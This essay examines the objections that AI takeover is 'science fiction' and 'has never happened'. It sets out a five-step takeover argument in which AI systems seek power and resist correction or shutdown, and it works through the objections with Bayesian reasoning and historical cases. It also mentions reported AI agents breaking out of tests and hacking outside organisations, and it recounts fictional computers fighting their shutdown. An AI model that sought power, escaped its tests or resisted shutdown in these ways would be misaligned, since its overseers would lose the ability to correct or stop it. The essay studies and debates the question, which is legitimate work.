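# "It is science fiction" and "it has never happened": two objections to AI takeover arguments

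## The argument for AI takeover and two objections to it

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's resources and decisions against human wishes. Humans might go extinct, or they might survive with no say in their own future. Takeover is the extreme form of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. The statistician Irving John Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could soon far surpass human intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on that idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to warn of the danger.

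AI takeover, until then discussed mainly by specialists, became front-page news in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked outside organisations. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance at above 10 percent within ten years. Both remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), whose columnist rejects them. The argument is about future systems. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

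Many people dismiss the idea of an AI takeover, often on the grounds that it is science fiction or that it has never happened. Judging either objection requires some knowledge of the argument they are dismissing.

### The argument in five steps

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reduces the argument to three claims: AI systems more capable than any human will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be bad for people, and such systems would be able to take control of the future. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same argument at greater length. It treats separately two points that Grace includes in her larger claims: why power is useful for almost any aim, and why people could not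 simply fix the problem afterwards. Together, the two accounts give five steps.

1. Developers build very capable, goal-directed AI systems.
2. Some of these systems have aims that conflict with human wishes.
3. Power serves most aims, so these systems tend to seek it.
4. They are able to win it.
5. People can then no longer correct the systems or shut them down.

A system is goal-directed, roughly, if it selects actions for the outcome they lead to, as a chess program selects moves that lead to checkmate. Grace lists three reasons to expect such systems. First, they are commercially valuable, because a customer can give them an objective and leave the planning to them. Second, training may produce them even where nobody intends it. Third, a system with inconsistent preferences works against itself, so it is under some pressure to become more consistent, and therefore more goal-directed,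 over time.

Step 2 is about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims or shows behaviour its developers did not intend. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate it with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. It is hard to state exactly what one wants, and training may instil a different aim from the one the developers intended. Grace adds that a bad aim can look like a good one for some time. An AI system whose only aim is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to raise revenue in ways that wreck everything else.

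Bostrom calls the third step the instrumental convergence thesis. A system will do better at its final goal, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps the goal unchanged. The system need not hate anyone or value power for its own sake. Grace gives an example of how harmless-looking aims can conflict. One person wants all things to be red, and another wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy them both, but their aims conflict once there is too little energy to make them.

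Grace allows for two routes through step 4. In the fast one, AI systems invent decisive technologies or improve themselves too quickly for anyone to keep up. In the slow one, they accumulate money and influence because they are better than people at getting them. Step 5 follows from the earlier steps. People notice that something is wrong and try to turn the system off, but a system that does better by staying on, and that plans better than they do, has reason to have prepared for this.

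Each step depends on the ones before it, so a critic can defeat the argument by refuting any one of them. The probability of takeover is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance arrives at about 33 percent for takeover, while someone who gives each step 50 percent arrives at about 3 percent. Fairly modest disagreements about the steps therefore lead to very large ones about the conclusion.

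Many critics try to refute specific steps of the argument. Grace herself spends most of her essay looking for flaws in it. Against step 1, she suggests that buyers may prefer what she calls weak pseudo-agents, systems that make a desired outcome more likely in familiar settings without searching for new ways to bring it about. Against step 2, she points out that AI has learned very accurately what human faces look like, and might learn human values about as accurately, which could be close enough. *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a 2026 opinion piece in Live Science, disputes steps 4 and 5 on the grounds that AI stops working without electricity, cooling, chips and technicians. All of these objections may be wrong, but finding out requires looking at how AI systems work.

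### The objections as premises and conclusions

Swoboda and colleagues also offer a method for dealing with objections that circulate mostly in interviews and opinion columns, which is to rewrite each one as numbered premises and a conclusion and then see which premise is weak. They apply it to three other complaints about AI risk, among them the complaint that it distracts from present harms. The science-fiction objection looks like this in the same treatment:

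- Premise 1: Takeover scenarios resemble science fiction, or come from it.
- Premise 2: Claims that resemble science fiction, or come from it, deserve little belief.
- Conclusion: Takeover scenarios deserve little belief.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is probably the best-known exponent of the science fiction objection. TechSpot reported that, looking back on 2025, he complained of a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". In July 2026 he went further and called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). His remarks fit the premises above only loosely. In those reported by TechSpot, he granted that dismissing either side entirely is "too simplistic", and his main complaint was that the stories are unhelpful to industry and government, which they could be even if they were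 true.

Hardly anyone disputes that takeover scenarios resemble science fiction. The claim that they come from science fiction is a separate objection, about why people believe them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has profited from a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. Both objections bear mainly on premise 2.

In its pure form, the objection discredits all five steps by association, but some writers apply it to particular steps. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls self-improving AI a "trope" that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, which bears on the capability that steps 1 and 4 require. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) addresses step 3, arguing that tales of machines with a will to survive and a hunger for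 resources reveal more about people than about language models. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* opens with "a persistent trope of science fiction" and then argues, without relying on that opening, that intelligence is not measurable on one scale, that self-improvement levels off and that machines do not grow goals of their own.

The no-precedent objection has the same shape:

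- Premise 1: Nothing similar to AI takeover has ever happened.
- Premise 2: Events of a kind that has never happened deserve little belief.
- Conclusion: AI takeover deserves little belief.

If the "it has never happened" objection applies to particular steps of the argument, it applies to the last two. The absence of past takeovers is little evidence about whether companies will build goal-directed systems, which they are openly trying to do. It might be some evidence about whether a newcomer can seize power over everyone and keep it.

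People often cite a record of failed predictions in place of a record of events. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared a third world war unavoidable in 1979, and that a 1982 best-seller said people would soon have to choose between abolishing nuclear weapons and ending everything. "Neither happened, of course," he writes, and AI is the latest item on his list. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, once referred to the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". This record is evidence about forecasters more than about machines, and it depends on which forecasts are included. Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, concludes that catastrophic predictions about technology overestimate the harm, but the failures he cites include Ken Olsen's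 1977 remark that nobody had a reason to keep a computer at home and Steve Ballmer's 2007 dismissal of the iPhone, both of which underestimated a technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay about the same run of failed prophecies, concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs to be assessed separately.

That concession matters because both objections try to settle the question without examining the argument's steps. *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, an undated blog post criticizing the left-wing writer named in its title, parodies both objections by arguing that nuclear war is not worth worrying about because it has never happened and sounds like science fiction.

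Still, skipping the steps is sometimes justified. A physicist who receives plans for a perpetual-motion machine can reject them without finding the faulty gear, because the conservation of energy is far better established than anything in the plans. Such a shortcut is only as reliable as the general rule behind it. Both objections therefore depend mainly on premise 2, and on whether "claims like this are false" or "things like this do not happen" is anywhere near as reliable as the conservation of energy.

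### Impossible, improbable or too speculative

Objectors also differ in what they conclude. "Little belief" covers at least three positions, and an objection might support one without supporting the others.

The boldest claim is that takeover is impossible. Donald Trump came close to this in September 2026 when he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian. Huang's "0% chance" is narrower than it sounds. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reports it as the chance of AI ending the world by 2030, and a person could accept that and still expect a takeover in 2045. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) is similarly specific in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, which treats extinction by 2030 as a fantasy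 but grants that AI carries many real risks.

A second position is that takeover is possible but improbable. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction through AI by the end of the century, from a study of 89 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions) and other experts. That is about one chance in 260, and it leaves out any takeover that people survive. Someone who accepts the figure can fairly call extinction through AI improbable, and might still want governments to spend money on preventing it, as they already do with asteroids.

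The third position is that the claim is too speculative to guide policy, whatever its probability. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told the Los Angeles Times that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", since all of them rest on assumptions that nobody can test. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the takeover thesis "a speculative hypothesis" with no demonstrated probability. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang urges policymakers not to restrict AI on the basis of scenarios that have not materialised. Researchers writing in Scientific American also distrusted such forecasts as a guide to policy, but they described a way to still investigate the question, by stating a hypothesis about AI and extinction and trying to prove it wrong.

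People often hold the second and third positions together, though they are hard to reconcile. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The philosopher Carissa Véliz, in the piece in The Irish Times, thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth than the pessimists, but also that predictions differ so widely "because we are clueless". If we are clueless, we have no grounds for a low number either. The two positions are compatible only if there is some reason to start with a low prior probability and keep it until evidence arrives.

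### Priors, odds and base rates

A prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. How far the evidence should move that probability depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

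odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose someone wakes up thinking there is a 20 percent chance that it rained overnight, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then she sees that her car is wet. The car is wet after 90 percent of rainy nights and, because of dew or a sprinkler, after 15 percent of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 15, or 6. Multiplying 1 to 4 by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent. If the car had been dry, the ratio would have been 10 to 85, about 0.12, and the probability would have fallen to roughly 3 percent. If she had noticed only that the street was quiet, and it is quiet equally often after rainy and dry nights, the ratio would have been 1 and her estimate should have stayed at 20 percent.

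Both objections can be put in these terms. For the science-fiction objection, the evidence is the resemblance to stories, and premise 2 becomes the claim that the likelihood ratio is far below 1, meaning that true warnings resemble science fiction much less often than false ones do. The no-precedent objection can either use history to justify a low prior or treat the absence of any takeover so far as evidence. In the second case, we have to ask how probable that absence would be if the danger were real.

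Priors often come from base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a group of past cases, called the reference class. A couple who estimate the length of their kitchen renovation by adding up the weeks for each task are taking the inside view, which means estimating from the details of the case itself. If they ask how long their neighbours' renovations took, they are taking the outside view, which means estimating from the record of similar cases. The five steps are inside-view reasoning about AI, and the no-precedent objection appeals to the outside view.

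A comment on the website of the writer Richard Hanania gives an example of that appeal: humanity has survived all of its roughly one hundred great inventions, from farming onwards, so the base rate of extinction by invention is close to zero. The calculation is correct for that reference class, but choosing the class is the hard part. The same comment describes a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, a case in which nobody would be reassured by the fact that no starship has ever killed anyone.

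## What a claim's resemblance to science fiction shows

People who call AI takeover science fiction can mean at least three things. Some mean that the resemblance alone counts against it. Others mean that people believe in it only because of films, not evidence. Still others mean that the things science fiction depicts rarely happen. A reply to one of these objections often doesn't answer the others.

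### Bare resemblance

A claim's resemblance to science fiction is evidence about whether it is true only if fiction depicts true and false claims at different rates. Suppose a historian collects 100 old, bold claims about future technology, 20 of which came true. Writers love bold technology and cannot tell in advance which kinds will work, so suppose they put 18 of the 20 true claims and 72 of the 80 false ones into stories. That is 90 percent of both groups, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Of the 90 claims that appeared in stories, 20 percent came true, the same share as in the whole collection, so knowing that a claim had appeared in a story would not have helped the historian judge whether it came true.

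Writers may have some preference for the impossible. If they had used 16 of the 20 true claims and 76 of the 80 false ones, the ratio would be 80 percent to 95 percent, or about 0.84, and someone who started at 20 percent would drop to about 17 percent. The objection requires a much bigger effect, because dropping from 20 percent to 1 percent takes a ratio of about 1 to 25. If 95 percent of false claims had appeared in fiction, only about 4 percent of the true ones could have, so writers would have had to miss nearly every important technology that later arrived. Yet flights to the Moon, video calls and atomic bombs all appeared in fiction before they existed.

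"That sounds like science fiction" feels like a reason for doubt partly because fiction passes over dull changes. No great novel foresaw the shipping container, for example. Someone who knows only that a forecast sounds like science fiction can infer that it describes something dramatic, and dramatic changes are rarer than dull ones. But anyone who knows the forecast is about machines taking control of the world already knows it is dramatic, and has presumably given it a low prior for that reason. Lowering the estimate again because there are films about it counts the same fact twice.

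Some people who dismiss takeover as science fiction prefer to discuss the harm AI does now. *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, a post on an internet forum, points out that writers imagined many of those harms too. In Damon Knight's 1958 story "Thing of Beauty", a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition under his nephew's name and wins. In 2022 judges at the Colorado State Fair gave a blue ribbon to an image made with the program Midjourney, not realising that a machine had produced it. A 1953 comic has robots that discriminate against one another by the colour of their casing. In a 1958 story by Isaac Asimov, officials put a man under house arrest because a computer predicts that he will commit murder. A reader who applied the science-fiction objection consistently in 1960 would have dismissed biased algorithms and predictive policing along with takeover.

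A comment below the post correctly points out that faster-than-light spacecraft, teleportation and antigravity are also staples of science fiction, and none of them is close to happening. This fits the calculation above. With a ratio near 1, we would expect science fiction to contain many true claims, such as the harms in the post, as well as many that are false so far, such as the spacecraft. Physics was always the reason to expect video calls and not faster-than-light travel. Relativity is an obstacle to such travel, but no known law prevents a machine from planning better than a person does.

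The same commenter doubts that many people reason from "there are stories about this" to "it will not happen", and thinks they more likely mean that nobody has seen anything like takeover outside fiction, that there is no clear way for it to happen by well-understood means, and that it would require other things known only from fiction, such as nanotechnology or a secret way of controlling human minds. This is a better argument, but it uses "science fiction" as shorthand for a judgement about the evidence and about step 4, the ability of AI systems to win power, so it no longer depends on resemblance.

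That judgement needs checking against the details. Grace's slow route through step 4, the gradual accumulation of money and influence, requires no nanotechnology. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) concede that some stories about future AI contain far more detail than the evidence supports, but reply that parts of those stories have a research literature. Engineers have studied for decades how a local failure spreads through power grids and other interdependent systems. Their studies make it reasonable to investigate whether an AI failure could spread in the same way. They do not come close to showing that humanity could never recover from one, and Sienicki and Sienicki say this needs separate evidence.

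### The comparison with *The Terminator*

The Los Angeles Times columnist who rejected the September warnings described takeover as a scenario "once chiefly identified with the Terminator movies". People who worry about AI have often answered such remarks by denying the resemblance. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that AI risk does not look much like *The Terminator*, which she described as a story where robots develop a deep loathing for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could wipe out humanity, complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject.

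skluug, a pseudonymous essayist who quotes both of them, thinks they have misremembered the films and ought to concede the comparison. In the first film, a character explains that the military computer Skynet came to see all people as a threat. In the sequel, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew after they discuss shutting it down, because losing HAL would jeopardise the mission. Neither computer needs to hate anybody. Staying switched on is useful to them, which is step 3 of the takeover argument, and the failed attempt to unplug Skynet is a fair picture of step 5.

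The argument for AI takeover also differs from *The Terminator*. It doesn't involve time travel. The war in the film is a roughly even fight, which skluug attributes to the plot, since there would be no film if humans stood no chance. Humans might stand no chance against a system much more capable than they are, so in that respect the outcome the argument predicts is worse than the film's. The film also shows a single system turning on humanity suddenly, while some researchers think it more likely that many systems would gain influence gradually.

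Conceding the resemblance barely weakens the takeover argument, because the disagreement was never about premise 1. Asteroid impacts are also the subject of films, which is no reason to think them less likely. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* both came out in 1998, a few years after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, credits the films with helping to win political support for work on asteroid impacts.

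skluug does go too far in the other direction, though, by suggesting that there are so many stories about rogue AI because the danger is so plausible. There are also a great many stories about vampires. A plot needs conflict and an opponent, and a machine that turns on its makers supplies both whether or not such a machine could exist. If the number of films is no evidence against takeover, it is no evidence for it either.

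### Where the belief comes from

A different complaint is that people who expect AI to take over do so because they grew up watching it happen on screen.

The "genetic fallacy" is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for and against it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was no reason to accept or reject the structure, because other chemists could test the idea, and it passed. Similarly, if someone first thought of AI takeover while watching a film, that makes the five steps no stronger or weaker.

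The origin of a belief does matter when the belief itself is the evidence. Most people cannot assess the takeover argument in detail and rely on experts, so they need to know how likely the experts would be to warn them if there were no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then hears a warning from an expert who would give it in 80 percent of cases where the danger is real and 10 percent of cases where it is not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her estimate rises to about 30 percent. Now suppose the expert grew up on robot films, which made him so ready to see danger that he would give the same warning in 60 percent of cases where there is none. The ratio falls to 80 divided by 60, or about 1.3, and her estimate rises only to about 7 percent. Warnings from nine colleagues who grew up on the same films would add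 little, because they would not be independent of his.

This discount does not apply to parts of the argument that listeners can check for themselves, such as the reasoning behind step 3. But nobody can derive a figure like "above 10 percent within ten years" from public premises, so it is mostly testimony, and the expert's background is relevant to it.

The science writer Philip Ball mainly criticises the reliance on testimony. In two articles in the autumn of 2026, he argued that the public had been far too deferential to people in the AI industry. In Prospect he finds it odd that the resignation of Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, set off a panic over claims that others had been making for years. He thinks this happened because the industry has set the terms of the debate. In his account, it has capitalised on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of super-smart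 men whose inventions nobody else can understand. The myth spreads because political and cultural commentators have few means of challenging scientists and technologists, and Ball thinks the industry's leaders may now believe it themselves. He writes that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not about probabilities.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in good faith, but complains that nobody questioned them properly. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's agents, a story that Ball says he could have improvised without any inside knowledge. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen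 when the experts themselves were saying such things.

Much of this is fair as criticism of testimony. A probability given without reasoning should not move a listener far, and Sanders was asking people to take the experts' word. But Ball's discount has to apply in both directions. He applies it to Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. It should also apply to Huang's dismissals, since his company sells the chips. Even a reader who accepts everything Ball writes about framing learns only how much weight to give the headlines. Whether AI systems would seek power and could win it is still an open question.

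Other critics focus on the believers' temperament rather than on films. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months, a decade earlier, among people who feared superintelligent AI. Their best-known thought experiment was Bostrom's paper clip maximiser, an AI system that converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips because its owners told it to make as many as possible. O'Connell was never persuaded, and came to see their rationalism as so extreme that it amounted to a kind of madness. He may be right about them, but eccentric people can still notice a real problem, and he acknowledges that the thought experiment was deliberately absurd.

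### The idea before the films

The dates also count against the claim that films planted the idea. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, but the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He applied the new theory of evolution to machinery and concluded, partly in jest, that machines would one day hold supremacy over people. He later used the idea in his novel *Erewhon*. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", has artificial workers rise up and kill almost everyone.

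Scientists then took up the idea. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine that runs too fast for them to interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In his 1965 paper on machines that design better machines, Good noted that the problem of controlling them seldom came up outside science fiction, which he said was sometimes worth taking seriously. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science-fiction novels, predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 and end the human era.

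This history gives the objection some support. Turing cited a novel, Good mentioned science fiction with approval, and Vinge wrote it. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) describes science and science fiction influencing each other, with writers such as Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke inspiring several generations of scientists and engineers. He worries that popular stories make certain ideas canonical, whether or not they are valid, and crowd out alternatives. This worry seems reasonable, and it would explain why researchers spend more time on a machine that seizes power than on less dramatic ways for AI to go wrong. Stories may also distort people's sense of how likely a plot is, an error that Yudkowsky calls generalising from fictional evidence. They may even affect AI systems, since developers train the systems on them.

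Still, a history of influence does not by itself show that the reasons are bad. Turing's point about machines that do not die, Wiener's about speed and Good's about machines that design machines would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever written a robot story. Not everyone who considered the idea accepted it, either. According to Grba, the mathematician John von Neumann thought about runaway AI in the mid-1940s and rejected it.

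Grba also objects to the argument itself, saying that software built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom would agree, since power is only a means in step 3. The film version, in which a machine becomes conscious and decides to rule, seems to have misled Grba here. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 reply by Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe to another sceptic, makes the same correction. The danger they describe comes from deploying a system that pursues its objectives more intelligently than the people who specified them, possibly with no way to undo the result. It does not require a "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They add that, to their knowledge, none of the early figures who pointed to this risk had claimed that superintelligent AI was imminent.

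Ball's case is also limited because today's AI companies, which may well profit from the old stories, did not exist when Turing and Wiener gave their warnings. Ball acknowledges that the warnings are old, but he traces them back only about a decade.

### How often science fiction comes true

A sceptic could set psychology aside and argue from science fiction's track record. On this argument, writers have been predicting flying cars and Moon colonies for a century, and hardly any of their predictions have come true.

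Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked a small firm called Arb Research to examine the predictions of the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had made many predictions about technology and were famous for something other than being right. Arb gathered 475 files of the writers' essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and searched them for predictions. Scorers judged how far into the future each prediction reached, whether it had come true, whether it was purely about technology, and how difficult it had been on a scale from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky then kept the predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead.

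The shares below leave out predictions that Arb judged ambiguous or near misses.

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| Technology only | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were right in 171 of 389 predictions, or 44 percent. If the 69 ambiguous cases are counted as failures, the figure is 37 percent. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth, but he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.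 Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that there would be no time travel.

Karnofsky calls the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. He has an interest in that conclusion, since he has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he admits that there is no benchmark for what counts as good. Some of the scores are also debatable. Arb first credited Heinlein with foreseeing that one electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent, then agreed to downgrade this to ambiguous after a reader objected. Luu, a blogger who scored a different group of futurists, got much lower figures, including 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku. The results clearly depend heavily on which forecasters are chosen and how strictly they are scored.

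A more basic limit of the Arb figures is that they include no predictions from fiction. The table covers only what three novelists predicted when speaking for themselves, and writing a plot is different from making a prediction. Clarke helped to write *2001*, but he was not forecasting that a computer would kill a spaceship's crew in that year. Most plots also have no deadline, so it is unclear when to count one as having failed, and nobody has a complete list of plots from which to calculate a rate. Most of the forecasts quoted above are about devices and space travel, which have little to do with whether humanity could lose control of its future. The table therefore does not show that takeover has a 44 percent chance.

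The sceptic's own figure is no more reliable, because it comes from remembering predictions that failed, such as flying cars, and forgetting ones that came true, such as video calls. If someone managed to count and found that one science-fiction plot in a hundred comes true, that would justify starting with a low prior for takeover. We would still have to adjust that estimate up or down using the evidence on each of the five steps.

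### Wells's atomic bombs

The usual counterexample to the science-fiction objection is H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, published in 1914, which describes the industrial use of atomic energy and a war in which aircraft drop atomic bombs on cities. *Anniversary*, an American Nuclear Society article on the history of the chain reaction, notes that a character in the novel solves the problem of releasing atomic energy in 1933.

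On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, probably the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in England that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". He already knew of the idea, having discussed Wells's novel in public soon after it appeared. The day after Rutherford's speech, according to *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of a history of the atomic bomb, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a street in London when he saw how it might work. Splitting nuclei one at a time takes more energy than it releases. But if an element could be found that releases two neutrons whenever it absorbs one, each could split another nucleus, so that one split leads to two, then four, then eight.

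The details only partly support the common telling of this story as a triumph of fiction over expertise. Szilard had read the novel about a year earlier, but by his own account he took it for mere fiction, and he did not credit it as an inspiration. Rutherford was also more careful than the popular version suggests. According to the historian Badash (1986), he dismissed anyone who thought atomic energy usable "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", which was correct at the time. The cable report in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) left out this qualification and described experiments as proving the hopes to be moonshine.

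Wells had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on the energy inside radioactive atoms, so his plot had some real physics in it. But he was still wrong about a great deal, including bombs that go on exploding for weeks and a war that ends in a world government. A reader in 1914 who wanted to know which parts to believe would have learned more from Soddy than from the novel.

People remember *The World Set Free* because it came true, so it doesn't show how often such stories do. It does refute the objection as a strict rule, since anyone who dismissed atomic bombs because they came from a novel would have been wrong within about thirty years. Physicists changed their minds for other reasons. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction gave them a mechanism, and the discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938 gave them an element that might work. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds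 It, recounts that even then Enrico Fermi's first response to the chain reaction was "Nuts!" Asked what he meant, Fermi called it a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent, and his colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote. They now disagreed about how many neutrons uranium gives off, which physicists could measure. In December 1942 Fermi's own team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

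## How stories distort estimates of risk

People who agree that a film is not evidence about AI may still let one influence their estimate of the risk without noticing. Fiction can raise the estimate by making one version of takeover vivid, or lower it by making the whole subject seem silly.

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky's account of "generalising from fictional evidence" starts with the fact that a novelist has to pick one outcome. A forecaster can give war a 30 percent chance and a peaceful settlement a 50 percent chance, and admit to having no idea about the rest. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a parody in which a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent.

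The choices a writer makes are easy to overlook in a finished story. In *The Matrix*, machines defeat humanity, keep people alive in capsules and feed them a simulated world. Those are at least three separate claims under one short title. Someone who asks whether AI will turn out like *The Matrix* has skipped the hard step of finding reasons to consider that future rather than any of the thousands of others.

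People later recall the story as if it had happened. Yudkowsky finds that they respond to talk of very smart AI by asking whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were citing history. They do this even though hardly anyone believes the films, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear attack in the series. Yudkowsky has made the same mistake. When someone cited a character in one of Vinge's novels as a sign that linking brains to computers would not raise intelligence much, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then realised that the character wasn't real.

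In a paper quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that audiences build "synthetic experiences" out of both the facts and the fiction in a story, rather than keeping only the facts. These experiences affect how audiences understand real politics.

Part of the explanation is probably the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when examples are memorable for another reason, such as a film's striking special effects.

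Film-makers also choose which examples exist. In 2002 Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but no fun to watch. He used the term "good-story bias" for the resulting tendency to overestimate the probability of futures that make good plots. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* adds a commercial motive, since frightening stories attract bigger audiences than happy ones.

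The pressures of storytelling can push estimates of AI takeover risk up or down. Studios prefer a menacing machine to a useful one, which makes takeover seem more likely. They also prefer a war that people can win to one that is over before anybody notices, which makes an attempted takeover seem easier to survive. And they rarely show a slow takeover, so few people have a picture of one.

Stories can also make people dismiss a claim. Many people assume that whatever sounds absurd is false, without estimating its probability, and a link to a film is often enough to make a claim sound absurd. One researcher, replying to Yudkowsky, recalled giving talks about self-replicating killing machines in space, which the novelist Fred Saberhagen had written about. Some listeners did not take the topic seriously, though they might have worried about more ordinary threats to humanity. Yudkowsky thinks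 people who read no science fiction are especially likely to dismiss claims this way, because they picture the future as the present with jetpacks.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between the scenario and their own lives.

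### Detailed scenarios and the conjunction fallacy

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as a suspension. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent, and the first group's was 0.14 percent.

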